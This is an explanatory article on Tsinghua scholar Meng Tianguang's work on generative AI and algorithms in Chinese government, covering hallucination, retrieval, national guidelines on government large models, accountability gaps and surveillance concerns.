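# Meng Tianguang on generative AI in public administration

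## Who Meng Tianguang is and how Chinese government came to use language models

Meng Tianguang (孟天广) is a professor of political science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He studies how the Chinese state governs with digital technology, especially how officials respond to citizens' requests. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has written, alone and with colleagues, about how AI affects public services, policy making and the daily work of officials. Much of this writing is about algorithms or AI in general, but some of it relates to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, and to large language models. These models are generative AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text so that they can continue and answer text.

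Chinese public bodies quickly adopted such models in the same years, at first without specific rules for using them. They use the term "government large model" (政务大模型) for a language model that a public body has adapted or installed for its own work.

### A scholar close to the offices he studies

According to his Tsinghua University profile, Meng earned his first degree and his doctorate at Peking University, spent a year of his doctoral training at Harvard, and came to Tsinghua as a postdoctoral fellow in 2013. He has been a tenured full professor since December 2022.

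Meng studied government responsiveness before he wrote about ChatGPT. In 2017 he and two co-authors published a survey experiment on when Chinese officials are receptive to citizen participation. His later joint papers cover selective responsiveness among local officials who make budgets, and Beijing's 12345 hotline, which residents call with questions and complaints. One, from 2025, compares the hotline with its counterpart in New York. Hotlines were also among the first places where Chinese cities tried language models, so Meng already knew the setting well.

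He has also been deputy director of Tsinghua's Laboratory of Computational Social Science and National Governance since December 2021 and of its Institute for Digital Government and Governance since October 2024. In June 2025 he became deputy chair of a national technical committee on the governance of the platform economy. In December 2025 the National Data Administration, the central agency for data policy, carried his commentary on paid data circulation as an "expert interpretation".

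All this puts him near the people who commission and run government systems. It probably helps him get access to officials and administrative data, and it gives a reader some reason to check whether he discusses failures as readily as benefits. The profile doesn't show that he designed a government model or drafted a national rule on one. In its selected list of his books and papers, the only titles that name language models or chatbots are two works about research, a handbook on DeepSeek and ChatGPT for scholars and a joint paper on classifying historical documents.

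### Why a language model can misstate a rule

A language model works by continuing text. Developers feed it an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well which fragment of a word comes next. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. To produce a reply, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete.

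The model does not look up the law at any point in that loop. Suppose a resident asks which papers a food stall needs for a licence in one district of one city. The training text contained many such lists, from many cities and years, so the model can assemble a typical one, with a typical deadline and fee. If the district changed its rule last month, the answer will be wrong but read as well as a correct one. This is usually called hallucination, which means that a model gives a fluent answer that is false or has no source.

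Chen Hailiang and Yu Miao explain in *从人工窗口到智能问答* ("From staffed counters to intelligent question answering") why government questions are hard for language models. Most of the training text comes from public web pages, which contain little about specialist rules. Policies also change often, and the person asking usually doesn't know enough to spot a mistake.

The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a store of official documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. The user can also see which document an answer is based on. Chen and Yu, of the University of Hong Kong, compared this method on government and legal questions with an unmodified model and a fine-tuned one, which had extra training on the subject. The fine-tuned model came closest to the reference answers in style and wording but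 hallucinated more than the unmodified model. Retrieval produced markedly fewer contradictions than fine-tuning, at about a fifth of the cost. A model that an agency advertises as "trained on government data" may therefore sound more like an official without being more accurate.

A test from September 2025 suggests why retrieval helps. In *警惕 AI“信口开河”* ("Beware of AI talking off the top of its head"), Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested 37 American and Chinese models in Chinese and found them better at staying consistent with the text or context at hand than at avoiding factual errors. Retrieval relies on that stronger ability, because the model has to stay faithful to a passage instead of recalling a fact. Their ranking of the models is out of date now that newer ones have been released, but the distinction between the two kinds of error still holds.

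Errors remain because either step can go wrong. The search may return last year's notice, or the neighbouring district's, and the model may misread the right one. Someone also has to keep the documents current. A draft plan for 2026–2027 from Beijing's municipal government, *北京市全面深化“一网通办”推进政务服务数智化发展行动计划*, proposes a single citywide knowledge base for public services, with routine collection, labelling and updating. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, recommends retrieval mainly for uses that need less precision. For uses that need more, CAICT's *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a report on government AI agents written with Peking University, favours knowledge graphs, which store rules and the links between them in structured form. Yu Guoming, Jin Liping and Su Fang (2026) argue in *大模型幻觉的表现特征、效应争议及潜在价值* that technical means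 can hardly eliminate hallucination, because these systems are inherently opaque and probabilistic.

### From vendors' products to local governments

CAICT surveyed the field in December 2023, and its *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023) lists at least 56 Chinese vendors with large-model products for government, 15 of which had registered their models with the regulator. Public services drew the most vendors, 29, followed by urban management with 20. Baidu had built a question-answering assistant for the 12345 hotline in Wuxi, and Xiamen's human resources bureau had replaced human agents on an advice line with a model.

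Hotlines are an attractive place to use language models because they receive many simple calls. Beijing's hotlines received 11.04 million calls in 2020 and 75.92 million in 2022, of which 88% were simple requests for advice or information, according to figures cited by CAICT.

CAICT's figure of 56 is a count of sellers compiled from public data, so it doesn't show how many agencies used the products or how often. It also covers "large models" of every kind, including an image-recognition model that Huawei and the city of Xi'an connected to cameras. CAICT placed China in an "initial exploratory stage". General rules for generative AI services had existed since July 2023, but no national document dealt with government departments' use of such services.

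The second step came with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a count by the Chinese technology think tank Zhiding that at least 72 provincial and city governments had deployed it by early March. Guiyang used it for a chatbot, for its 12345 hotline and for dispatching emergency services. Beijing introduced a 24-hour adviser, called an "AI civil servant", for firms that need to register or file forms. Shenzhen trained its staff in February and assured residents that it had tested the model rigorously and would keep a professional team on call alongside it. Thome takes that assurance as a sign that people still distrusted such tools.

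Seventy-two governments in about two months is fast for public administration. The two counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because one is of vendors and the other of governments. A government that has "deployed" a model may also have changed very little of its work. Thome judged that the uses were limited for the time being to customer and business services, and said shortages of computing power and energy were slowing wider adoption.

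### The national guidelines of October 2025

Central policy caught up in the second half of 2025. In August the State Council (2025) issued its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, which aim for AI to play a clearly larger part in public governance by 2027. On 10 October the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the National Development and Reform Commission (the main planning agency) issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) for government departments at all levels. The guidelines list thirteen uses in four areas, and the two agencies describe them as a "basic reference" that they will adjust as practice develops.

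| Area | Uses |
|---|---|
| Public services | Answering questions; help with paperwork; matching people and firms to policies that benefit them |
| Social governance | Inspection by drone, camera and sensor; help for law enforcement; prediction of market risks |
| Office work | Drafting documents; finding information; sorting and assigning incoming tasks |
| Decision support | Disaster warning; emergency response; policy assessment; project review |

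Several of these, drone inspection for one, are not language-model tasks at all. Here too "large model" is the wider term.

The guidelines require departments to keep models in a "supportive" role and to strictly enforce content review wherever a model serves the public. Manual review is one of the measures departments may "reasonably" adopt for this, along with automatic risk control of the output and cross-checking between several models. A department could therefore apparently comply without having an official read each answer before a citizen sees it.

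The provisions on errors require departments to display a prominent warning about the model's limits, label what it generates, and keep its answers to the business at hand. Departments must also test a system before launch and monitor its accuracy afterwards. For general tasks such as question answering and drafting, they should choose only products that are proven on the market and that the vendor has filed with the regulator.

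The agencies use their firmest language on data security. Officials must keep state secrets, work secrets and sensitive information out of unclassified models, and departments must install technical guardrails to enforce this. The agencies also warn that individually harmless pieces of data may reveal something secret once a model combines them. Departments must protect personal information during training and use, and keep ledgers of where their training data and knowledge bases come from.

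Responsibility in the guidelines mostly means responsibility for security. Departments must define the security duties of everyone who processes data, trains a model or applies it, keep and audit logs, report incidents, and sign agreements with users on mutual rights and responsibilities. The guidelines include no procedure for citizens to contest a wrong answer or obtain redress, and they name no office that has to answer for the harm. That leaves room for an accountability gap, in which no person or body has to answer for a harmful decision.

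The guidelines also restrain the kind of rush seen in early 2025. County governments and those below them should in principle use models from the level above instead of building their own. Departments should avoid "digital formalism", which includes building redundant systems and forcing staff to use tools that don't help them.

### Agents and the rules of 2026

Since then attention has moved to AI agents, which plan a task, use other software and carry the task out. According to CAICT's agent report, a model that advises an official produces text, while an agent can also check application papers or start an approval procedure by itself, within the rules and permissions its operators have set. In December 2025 CAICT thought government agents were still at an early stage. By July 2026 Guangzhou had launched a municipal AI hub with 28 of them, according to Wang (2026), in *广州发布“穗智政”政务人工智能中枢，上线28个智能体*.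 In August Guangdong province released an AI toolkit for its officials. The People's Daily, in *从“会聊天”到“能办事”，政务AI迈出关键一步* (2026), presented the toolkit as a step from chatting to getting things done.

Three central agencies issued opinions on AI agents in general on 8 May 2026. The opinions, as translated alongside Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, distinguish decisions that only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may take alone. The user keeps the right to know and the final say. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to permit and may require filing, testing and recalls. The opinions also encourage agents that assist with administrative approvals. The "user" there could be the official who runs the agent or the applicant whose licence depends on it, and the opinions don't specify which of them has the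 final say.

A more general proposal, not specific to government, followed on 26 November, when the National Data Administration sought comments on a draft about data rules for AI. According to Zhang (2026), in *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展*, the draft covers responsibility for data flows and encourages payment for data.

On 24 November 2026, three Tsinghua bodies, including the laboratory where Meng is deputy director, published the newest overview of practice, a report on online government. Xiao (2026), in *网上政府从“能访问”迈向“会办事”，智能化驱动服务能级跃升*, summarises the report without naming Meng, so its positions cannot be attributed to him. The researchers gathered more than 200 examples of AI in use. Government departments recommended the examples themselves, so the collection does not show how common or reliable such systems are. The report is stricter about review than the 2025 guidelines. It recommends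 that a system answer only when it has a source, that a first check by AI followed by human review become a permanent arrangement, and that people be responsible for the check. Government departments have no duty to follow these recommendations.

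## The case for intelligent governance after ChatGPT

Intelligent governance (智能治理) is Meng's name for governing in the age of AI. In 2023 he used the term in the titles of an article in *Xuehai*, "智能治理：通用人工智能时代的治理命题" ("Intelligent governance: the question of governance in the age of artificial general intelligence"), and a textbook he edited. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can, which is a much broader notion than a language model that answers questions.

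"Intelligent governance" can mean governing with AI, such as having a model answer hotline calls, or governing AI, such as making the vendor register that model. The two can conflict, since an office that wants a tool to spread quickly has a reason to be lenient about its faults. Meng has worked on both. The textbook's subtitle, in Tsinghua University's English version, is "AI-driven modernization of governance", which suggests governing with AI. A paper he wrote with Zhao Juan and Chang Duofen is about governing AI. The two titles from 2023 don't show how he defines intelligent governance or whether he distinguishes between these activities, but he explained some of his reasoning at a roundtable that September.

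### What the state gains from digital technology

On 17 September 2023, the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences brought six scholars together to discuss digital technology, political communication and state governance. *数字善治与数字方法* ("Good digital governance and digital methods"; Ren Mengshan et al., 2024) is an edited record of the discussion. Meng spoke about digital technology in general and mentioned neither ChatGPT nor generative AI, so any conclusion about language models drawn from his remarks is an inference.

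Meng argued that digital technology strengthens the state by helping it understand a complex society, which it must do before it can decide or respond well. He also thought that it strengthens society because people can get political information more easily, easily take part by phone or online, and learn from one another in the process.

Meng used this pairing before ChatGPT existed. The title of an article he published in 2021 pairs "technical enablement" (技术赋能) with "technical empowerment" (技术赋权), and at the roundtable he used 赋能 ("enable") for the state and 赋权 ("empower") for society. His 2023 argument therefore continues one he had developed for hotlines, online portals and data, and it contains no mechanism specific to software that generates text.

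Meng's talk then covers how information moves within the state, between levels of government and between departments, and between the state and the public. Officials draw information from society, and citizens use what the state discloses to understand and supervise it. Meng claims that these flows used to be independent and that digital technology has tied them together, so a government's internal handling of information now affects its dealings with the public. For example, if a resident reports a blocked drain and the call centre can't pass the record to the water department, the resident gets a polite reply but the drain stays blocked. A language model on the phone line would make the reply more polite without getting the drain cleared.

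Meng called the resulting capacity "digital state capacity" (数字化国家能力) and gave it two goals. The first is to understand how society works, for instance by analysing public opinion and participation. The second is to intervene in, guide and regulate public opinion. He did not discuss how the second goal might harm people who disagree with the government. This omission matters more for generative AI than for older systems, because a tool that produces fluent text cheaply is as useful for steering opinion as for explaining permits.

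He also described two consequences that a more critical speaker might have called dangers. First, digital tools let the state bypass intermediary organisations and intervene directly with individuals or families. Second, the state can't make the technology it needs, so it depends on products bought from companies it also regulates, which mixes industrial policy with government purchasing. Meng thought this relationship might be more complicated than the one between government and traditional industries, but he didn't elaborate.

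Other participants went further. Zou Jun of Guangzhou University also observed that the government both buys technology and writes the rules for it, and concluded that this makes the ethical risks harder to control. Zou said that generative AI was already entering political governance on a large scale, that people had to face its biases, and that society relied too much on technology whose failures nobody can foresee, when one faulty program could throw a whole city into disorder. Huang Chuxin, of the host university, gave a more everyday example. When human staff go off duty and a robot takes over a government account, people get the same stock reply whatever they ask, and the government loses credibility. A language model would vary the wording, but it might still not give residents the answers they need.

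Hong Yu of Zhejiang University gave the most general warning, that people greet each new technology with futuristic hopes, but it may deliver far less once it operates within existing power relations and political culture. Meng does not mention wrong outputs, bias or over-reliance in the roundtable record. His topic, how digital technology affects relations between state and society, only partly explains the omission, because Zou had the same topic.

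### Zhou Zhibo on ChatGPT in government

*ChatGPT 模型引入我国数字政府建设* ("Introducing the ChatGPT model into China's digital government"; Zhou, 2023) is a better text from the same year for a case specifically about language models, and it spells out the risks. Zhou Zhibo, a law lecturer at Tianjin University of Finance and Economics, wrote it when OpenAI had not opened its programming interface to China and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were still planning rival products, so the paper is a forecast and reports no trial of a model in a Chinese office.

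Zhou expected ChatGPT to make digital government friendlier, more efficient and smarter. The friendliness argument is the most convincing. Zhou cites a report on the second half of 2020 which found that only 22% of the government platforms it covered offered inclusive features such as accessible browsing, translation or dialogue. A conversational model could explain the legal basis of a decision, the procedure and how to challenge it, in words the applicant understands. Zhou thought this would put citizens on a more equal footing with officials and reduce friction between them.

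The claims about efficiency and decision making are much weaker. Zhou expected the model to break down barriers between departments and to help agencies reach an optimal decision by putting issues into a form that an algorithm can process. But departments often keep data to themselves for reasons of law, budget or rivalry, and a program that predicts text removes none of these. Zhou also argued that ChatGPT would greatly reduce algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified differences in how a system treats people, because it can understand users of different ages and levels of education. But a system can understand people's requests and still treat them unequally. By contrast, Zou Jun warned about bias in generative AI a few months later. Neither scholar offers measurements.

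Zhou sorted the risks by who bears them: the state, the administration or the individual.

For the state, the danger is to data sovereignty, its control over data and digital infrastructure. Connecting ChatGPT to government platforms would give a foreign company information about critical systems, and the model's answers might reflect values that conflict with official ones. China would also depend on technology that its owner could withhold. Much of this quickly became outdated. Local governments have addressed the dependence on OpenAI by adopting DeepSeek, but a domestic system can also leak secrets, which is why the October 2025 guidelines restrict what officials may enter.

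The second group of risks concerns the public character of administration. A profit-seeking company with better technology than the government might gain more influence over citizens than the government has. Zhou's more precise worry is about responsibility. In ordinary administration, whoever makes a decision is answerable for it. Once a model takes part, officials can blame it for a mistake, and the law cannot easily impose administrative liability on a private supplier. A tool brought in to assist may also become the real decision maker if officials stop using their own judgement. Zhou illustrates this accountability gap with an example from Britain. After a failure in breast cancer screening came to light in 2018, the health service, the public health authority and the contractor that maintained the software blamed one another for the "algorithm error". The case shows how a chain of suppliers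 can make it unclear who is to blame, but it involved no language model, so it doesn't show how often chatbots would cause the same problem.

Finally, individuals face threats to their data rights. Zhou feared that a model would collect too much data about people, combine it for purposes they don't know about, keep it indefinitely and leak it. Chinese law limits storage to the shortest time necessary for the purpose, but Zhou found no time limit in ChatGPT's terms. People who worry about leaks may become reluctant to use digital government at all.

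Hallucination is missing from this list. Zhou attributed faulty decisions to opaque or skewed algorithms, but assumed that the model would keep public information accurate while attending to the citizen's feelings. For a hotline, accuracy is probably harder to achieve than a kind tone, and a citizen who is given a false deadline can lose a licence however kindly the answer is worded.

### Who should pay for a mistake

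Zhou's remedies are more concrete than anything Meng said at the roundtable. The agency that uses a model would be the first to answer for any harm to a citizen. Zhou also gives it a duty of prudent reliance. Before adopting a model, the agency must examine the supplier's qualifications and technology and sign a proper contract. While using it, the agency must take care over the input and decide whether to accept the output. If officials rely on the model too heavily and a wrong decision follows, the agency bears administrative liability. It can then pursue the supplier under the contract or civil law for a defective product, and bar the firm from future procurement.

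This arrangement clearly helps a resident who gets a wrong answer, because they can complain to one body and leave the agency and the supplier to argue about the cause. But Zhou proposes no standard for when reliance becomes excessive, so it is unclear whether an official who checks one answer in twenty has taken enough care. The rule also applies to administrative decisions, so if a chatbot merely tells a stallholder the wrong fee, a court would first have to settle whether the agency had decided anything.

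Zhou proposed three levels of data access. A model would never use material that bears on national security or personal privacy. It could use firms' trade secrets with the owner's consent, and everything else freely. The ban on private material is hard to reconcile with the benefits Zhou promised, which included having the model complete registrations, approvals and licences, because those files are full of personal details. Unless someone distinguishes private information from the rest much more precisely, the model can't handle many of the cases it was meant to speed up.

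Zhou also wanted clearer consent rules, penalties for platforms that misuse data, and lawsuits in which the platform must show that it was not at fault. Citizens could sue as a group, represented by a technology industry association. That is an odd choice, since the association's members could well be the defendants. The German draft law that Zhou cites in a footnote would have given consumer associations this role.

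Of the items on this list, Meng discussed only the state's reliance on private suppliers. He described it as a new kind of relationship between government and business, while Zhou saw it as a threat to the public character of government. Meng didn't discuss data sovereignty or the accountability gap in his contribution.

On individual rights, Zhou and Meng each supply something the other lacks. Zhou relies on a constitutional doctrine under which the state must protect citizens' basic rights against private parties. In this account, companies are the main threat, and the legislature, regulators and courts are the protectors. Meng never mentioned privacy, but his point that the state can now reach individuals and families directly makes it hard to see the state only as a protector. A chatbot run entirely by the government, on its own servers, would satisfy most of Zhou's concerns about companies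 but still give officials a detailed record of what each resident asked. Zhou Baohua of Fudan University, who took part in the same discussion as Meng, did mention the invasion of privacy that can follow when power penetrates further into society.

### Four headings for governing AI

Zhao Juan, Chang Duofen and Meng discuss the rules for AI in *国内外人工智能治理的发展进路* ("Paths of development in AI governance in China and abroad"). They start from the risks that AI brings as it spreads and propose a framework called TOPE, after its four dimensions: technology, organisation, policy and ethics. They use it to compare policy texts from the United States, the European Union, Japan and China. The framework covers all kinds of AI, in the economy as well as in government.

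An example, which is not theirs, shows its use. A city that puts a model on its hotline has to decide how the system retrieves documents (technology), which office keeps those documents current and reviews the answers (organisation), what rules bind the vendor and the staff (policy), and whether callers should know they are talking to a machine (ethics). A city that considers only the technology will miss the other three. Zhou mostly proposes policy remedies and says little about which officials would do the daily checking.

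In their abstract, Zhao, Chang and Meng say they examine similarities and differences in how the four governments handle each dimension. They do not single out any of the four there as a model or a warning. They conclude that every country should coordinate the four dimensions so that progress in one supports the others, and that countries should work together to build a connected global system for governing AI.

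Few people would object to that, but it doesn't resolve the hard cases, where the dimensions conflict. Logging every conversation makes a hotline easier to audit, but it also creates the store of personal data that Zhou worried about. The four headings help an official notice this conflict but not decide which consideration should win. The evidence is also limited, because policy texts record what governments have announced, and a government may announce strict review of AI output without hiring anyone to do it.

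### From governing to asking questions

Meng's Tsinghua University profile lists a selection of five press items from October 2025 to July 2026, including both his own pieces and coverage of his work. Most are not about public offices. One is the commentary on paid data circulation. Another, "Using AI to Study AI", published in *China Social Sciences Daily* on 4 February 2026, is about how AI is changing social science research. An interview with *Xinhua Daily Telegraph* in May 2026 is about investing in people as a source of growth. None of the five titles mentions officials or public services.

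The item most closely related to the daily use of language models is "When Answers Are at Our Fingertips, Learning to Ask Questions Becomes Even More Valuable", published in *Beijing Daily* on 10 July 2026. The idea also applies to office work. If a model can produce a draft or summary in seconds, more depends on whether the official asks for the right thing, such as the rule for this district and year instead of the general rule.

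The headline is about the value of asking, though, and doesn't mention officials who trust a model too much, so it would be a mistake to read it as a warning about over-reliance. Asking well is also a different skill from checking the reply, because a model can give an outdated answer, such as last year's fee, even to a precise question.

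## What algorithms do to officials, agencies and citizens

Meng also distinguishes governing with AI from governing AI in *算法政治* ("Politics of algorithms"), a paper written with Wu Peilin, a doctoral candidate at Tsinghua. Meng and Wu (2024) call these "governance by algorithms" and "governance of algorithms", and write almost entirely about the first. They use "politics of algorithms" to mean the study of how algorithms enter government and change power.

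Meng and Wu use "algorithms" to mean computer algorithms, especially ones that learn from data, and they count the people who run and repair a system as part of it. They mention generative AI only once, in a remark about how it is spreading through society. Much of their argument probably applies to language models, which are learning algorithms, but that is an inference. They also concede that their analysis is mostly normative, that their evidence comes mainly from single cases, and that they have not compared cases systematically or tested hypotheses.

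### Why governments adopt algorithms

Meng and Wu take four explanations from existing research. The functional explanation is that algorithms are useful because they are fast and consistent, save money on paperwork, tailor services to individuals and find patterns that help officials predict problems. These benefits are mostly expected ones. Meng and Wu cite a paper from the consultancy Deloitte for the savings.

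The organisational-fit explanation starts with Max Weber's account of bureaucracy as impersonal, specialised and bound by rules. An algorithm works in much the same way, so an office can absorb it easily. But Weber's "iron cage" of rules may then become an algorithmic one.

Social engineering is the belief that a state can redesign society scientifically. Believers blame past failures on inadequate technology, so each better tool revives their hopes. The last explanation is the ties between government and companies, which lobby officials to install the products they want to sell.

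The paper doesn't test which of these matters most. If function drives adoption, cities with overloaded hotlines should buy first. If belief or salesmanship drives it, cities will buy tools before anyone knows what to do with them. The October 2025 guidelines warn against "digital formalism", which suggests that central agencies saw a danger of such premature buying.

### How algorithms enter government

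An algorithm adopted by a government can work through three mechanisms, which Meng and Wu trace to Meng's 2023 article on intelligent governance. Their English abstract translates them as enablement, empowerment and augmentation. Meng had already used the first two as a pair, with enablement for the state and empowerment for society.

Enablement (赋能) includes systems that check welfare claims, spot traffic offences or help judges with sentencing. Meng and Wu add that it lets the state observe society and intervene in it across more areas, for longer and in finer detail, which they present as a gain.

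Empowerment (赋权) helps people voice demands and act together. The examples, both run by the government, are chatbots and software that analyses online posts so that officials can respond sooner. These tools make it easier for residents to ask and be heard, but give them no say over what officials do next.

Augmentation (赋智, literally "giving intelligence") improves decisions by having people and machines share the work. Here Meng and Wu borrow a classification from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, which sorts systems into eight types by whether their standards are fixed or adapt, whether they react to past data or predict, and whether they act by themselves or only recommend. A hotline program that suggests a department for each call reacts and recommends, while one that sends out inspectors by itself to residents it expects to complain again predicts and acts, even if both run on the same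 model.

Governments can obtain these systems in three ways:

- **With firms.** The government buys a system or sets up a joint venture. It gets professional technology, but it knows less than the seller, finds the seller hard to supervise and may be unable to explain an error.
- **Alone.** Officials and engineers work side by side, so they can adjust the system quickly and protect it better from people who try to trick it. The government also keeps the expertise. Few governments have the staff and money, so this is not the usual choice.
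- **With society.** Universities, non-governmental organisations or entrants in public competitions help build the system. This brings in new ideas, but the results are often narrow, unreliable and poor at large, complex tasks.

### Officials, departments and ranks

The paper's best evidence about agencies is a study of predictive policing by Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels, which Meng and Wu summarise. Police departments in Germany and the Netherlands both reorganised their work around predictive software. One arrangement became an "algorithmic cage" with tighter control from above, and the other an "algorithmic colleague" that supported cooperation between equals. Meng and Wu attribute the difference to organisational norms and administrative culture. The two cases show that the software alone doesn't determine the outcome, but they are too few to establish a general rule.

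The system's effect on individual officials' bureaucratic autonomy, meaning their room to use their own judgement, depends on how the office uses it. If it takes over routine decisions, officials lose discretion and mostly supervise it and handle exceptions. If it only advises, Meng and Wu think officials gain discretion because they decide what to do with the advice. In 2023, CAICT similarly expected large models to free lower-level staff from "endless paperwork" and make them coordinators and final decision makers. Whether that happens depends on how much time and authority staff have to disagree with the machine.

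Algorithms also shift power. Outside engineers and firms gain influence because they understand the system, and the department that controls it gains influence over other departments. Higher levels of government can see more of the information that lower levels used to keep to themselves. Meng and Wu argue plausibly for these shifts but don't measure them.

Wang Xixin, a law professor at Peking University, reaches similar conclusions in *数字行政与行政职权配置的变革逻辑* ("Digital administration and the changing allocation of administrative powers", 2025), which explicitly considers large models. Wang argues that digital systems move decisions to private companies, disrupt the administrative hierarchy and blur the division of work between departments. Chinese administrative law assumes that a statute fixes each body's powers and duties. If a shared platform in effect makes the decision, the body named in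 the statute may no longer be the one deciding.

Chinese scholars disagree about whether digital government should break out of hierarchy or cooperate with it. *数字科层制* ("Digital bureaucracy", 2024), which is not by Meng, argues that both camps underrate hierarchy's role in building the state, and that digital government should rely on it. Digital bureaucracy here means a hierarchical organisation whose work runs through digital systems.

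Meng took up the same term with Tang Meng in the first 2026 issue of the journal *Exploration and Free Views*. Meng's Tsinghua University profile lists their article as "重访数字科层制：数字革命下的现代政府组织" ("Revisiting digital bureaucracy: modern government organisation in the digital revolution"). The title doesn't show whether they think digital tools replace, strengthen or reshape hierarchy, or whether they reply to critics.

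In their 2024 paper, Meng and Wu come closest to arguing that algorithms reshape hierarchy. They treat hierarchy as the basic form of government organisation and expect algorithms to create new ways of coordinating within it. In a department that resembles the algorithmic cage, algorithms also strengthen hierarchy, since superiors gain control.

### What citizens stand to lose

Meng and Wu discuss harm to citizens at length, which Meng did not do at the 2023 roundtable. They begin with unequal power, arguing that people with money and connections can more easily game an algorithm, while those who refuse to be recorded as data may lose access to services. Automated decisions can also skip the stages where the public or experts would have had a say. Citizens harmed by the system may then struggle to get redress.

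The state also gains two gentler ways of intervening. It can act on predictions before anything happens, or build its rules into the design of a system so that people follow them without an order. Meng and Wu warn that both can fail because they simplify a complex society and impose rigid values on it.

Meng and Wu cite cases of these dangers, two of them Dutch. SyRI, a system that scored people for possible welfare fraud, ran from 2014 to 2020. The government refused to disclose how it worked, civil society groups sued, and a court in The Hague ordered the government to stop using it because it violated human rights norms. In the childcare benefits scandal, a risk model that the tax authority had introduced in 2013 wrongly classed tens of thousands of parents as potential fraudsters. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021. They also cite a 2022 Data Justice Lab report, which counted 61 government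 projects using automated decision systems that countries including the United States, Australia and Canada had cancelled or suspended.

These cases are good evidence that algorithms in government have done serious harm. But the two Dutch systems produced risk scores, not text, and none of the failures that Meng and Wu describe is Chinese. In the Netherlands, a cabinet that had to answer to voters and a court could also stop a harmful system. Meng and Wu don't discuss which Chinese institution could do the same.

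### One complaint, followed through

The following illustration does not come from Meng or his co-authors. An elderly woman calls her city's 12345 hotline and explains, in dialect, that fumes from the restaurant downstairs fill her flat every evening. Software transcribes the call. A language model summarises it, chooses a department, looks up the rules and drafts a reply. An operator approves the result.

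Errors can enter at each of these steps. The summary includes the "cooking smell" but omits that the woman has trouble breathing. The model sends the case to the environment bureau, although the urban management bureau handles restaurants in this district. The reply gives a five-day deadline for an inspection, based on a notice that the city has since replaced.

Bias is harder to see, because someone has to compare thousands of calls to find it. If the software processes dialect less accurately than standard Mandarin, callers like this one will get worse summaries and wait longer. If the city tuned the model on records from a time when officials neglected complaints from run-down estates, the model may learn to rank those complaints as less urgent.

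An operator who reads the first hundred of the model's drafts carefully and finds nothing wrong may start approving the rest at a glance. By Meng and Wu's reasoning, the operator's discretion has grown because the model's role is formally only advisory, but if managers count closed cases per hour, that discretion has almost disappeared.

Three weeks later the woman asks why nobody came. The environment bureau says it doesn't handle restaurants, the hotline centre blames the system, and the vendor blames the old notice in the city's files. The table shows who could reasonably be held responsible for each failure under Meng and Wu's three arrangements, though they don't assign responsibility this way themselves.

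| Failure | Government with a firm | Government alone | Government with society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated deadline in the reply | The department that keeps the notices, or the firm if its search ignored the current one | The department that keeps the notices, or the city's technical team | The department that keeps the notices, since outside contributors may have no duty to maintain the system |
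| Worse service for dialect speakers | The firm if the contract set a standard for dialect, otherwise the agency that accepted the system | The agency that chose the data and the tests | The agency that put the system into use, with the university explaining the fault |
| Approval without reading | The hotline centre and the managers who set the pace | The same | The same |
| Nobody takes the misdirected case | The hotline centre, which can then claim against the firm | The hotline centre, or the office above it and the bureaus | The hotline centre, since outside partners have no authority over departments |

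Changing the supplier does not prevent careless approval, which depends on how the centre organises its work. "Government alone" is also a less distinct category for language models than for older software. A city that installs DeepSeek's model on its own servers controls the documents, settings and logs, but a company trained the model, so the city's engineers may be unable to explain why it left out the woman's breathing trouble.

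Cities are already moving beyond this design. At a Tsinghua forum on 24 November 2026, a Shenzhen official presented the city's work on AI agents and on a single customer service desk for the whole government (Xiao 2026, *2026年清华大学国家治理研究院年会暨数字政府清华论坛举行*). If an agent is allowed to forward a case by itself, the operator no longer even glances at it.

### Blame and dependence on firms

Mei Lirun of Wuhan University worries about disputes like the one over the restaurant fumes. In *人工智能时代国家治理的算法依赖及其衍生难题* ("Algorithm dependence in state governance and the problems it creates"), Mei (2022) argues that an opaque algorithm gives everyone involved an excuse, since officials can blame the machine and its maker can find a reason too. Mei adds that a state that depends on algorithms also depends, in a sense, on the companies that can make them.

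Meng and Wu largely agree with Mei. They write that a government may evade responsibility by claiming that nobody can explain an algorithm's decision, or by blaming the firm that supplied the algorithm. They cite a later article by Mei on how technology shifts power inside the state, but not this one, so they aren't replying to it directly. Both arguments are about incentives, and neither Mei nor Meng and Wu count how often officials have used such excuses.

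In the 2024 paper, Meng and Wu come closest to an answer when they make the case for governments building their own systems, which would reduce dependence on firms. But they admit that most governments lack the means. Building their own systems would also help less with blame than with dependence, because a model can be just as opaque to a government that owns it. Meng and Wu end by urging the state, as both user and regulator of algorithms, to develop its ability to control them through technical and institutional design. They leave the details to future research and don't settle who should compensate a citizen.

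Mei is more specific and wants three kinds of state supervision: compulsory filing and explanation of algorithms, unannounced inspections, and open observation of their results. For the hotline, open results would probably help most. If the city published how often it misdirected calls from each district, residents could see a pattern that no single caller would notice. They would learn much less from the model being filed with a regulator. None of these measures gives the woman upstairs a right to redress, so Zhou Zhibo's rule that the agency answers first and pursues the supplier later would still be useful.

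### Surveillance of citizens and officials

The government also learns something about people from the complaints they make. In June 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in the United States published a translation of CAICT's 2023 survey. In its introductory note, CSET accepts that large models could improve local public services, but adds that many of the local governments using them focus on "early detection and suppression of social disturbances". CSET takes this as a sign that the models are strengthening China's surveillance state.

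This is an inference about purpose, made in a single sentence, and the note presents no case in which a language model identified a protester. CAICT's list of main uses includes hotlines, customer service, health care and education as well as urban governance. Still, a system built for service needs little technical change to be used for surveillance. Suppose forty workers call the hotline in one week about unpaid wages from the same building site. A model that groups the calls can alert the labour office, which may get the workers paid. The police can use the same list of names to visit the workers before they gather outside the site office.

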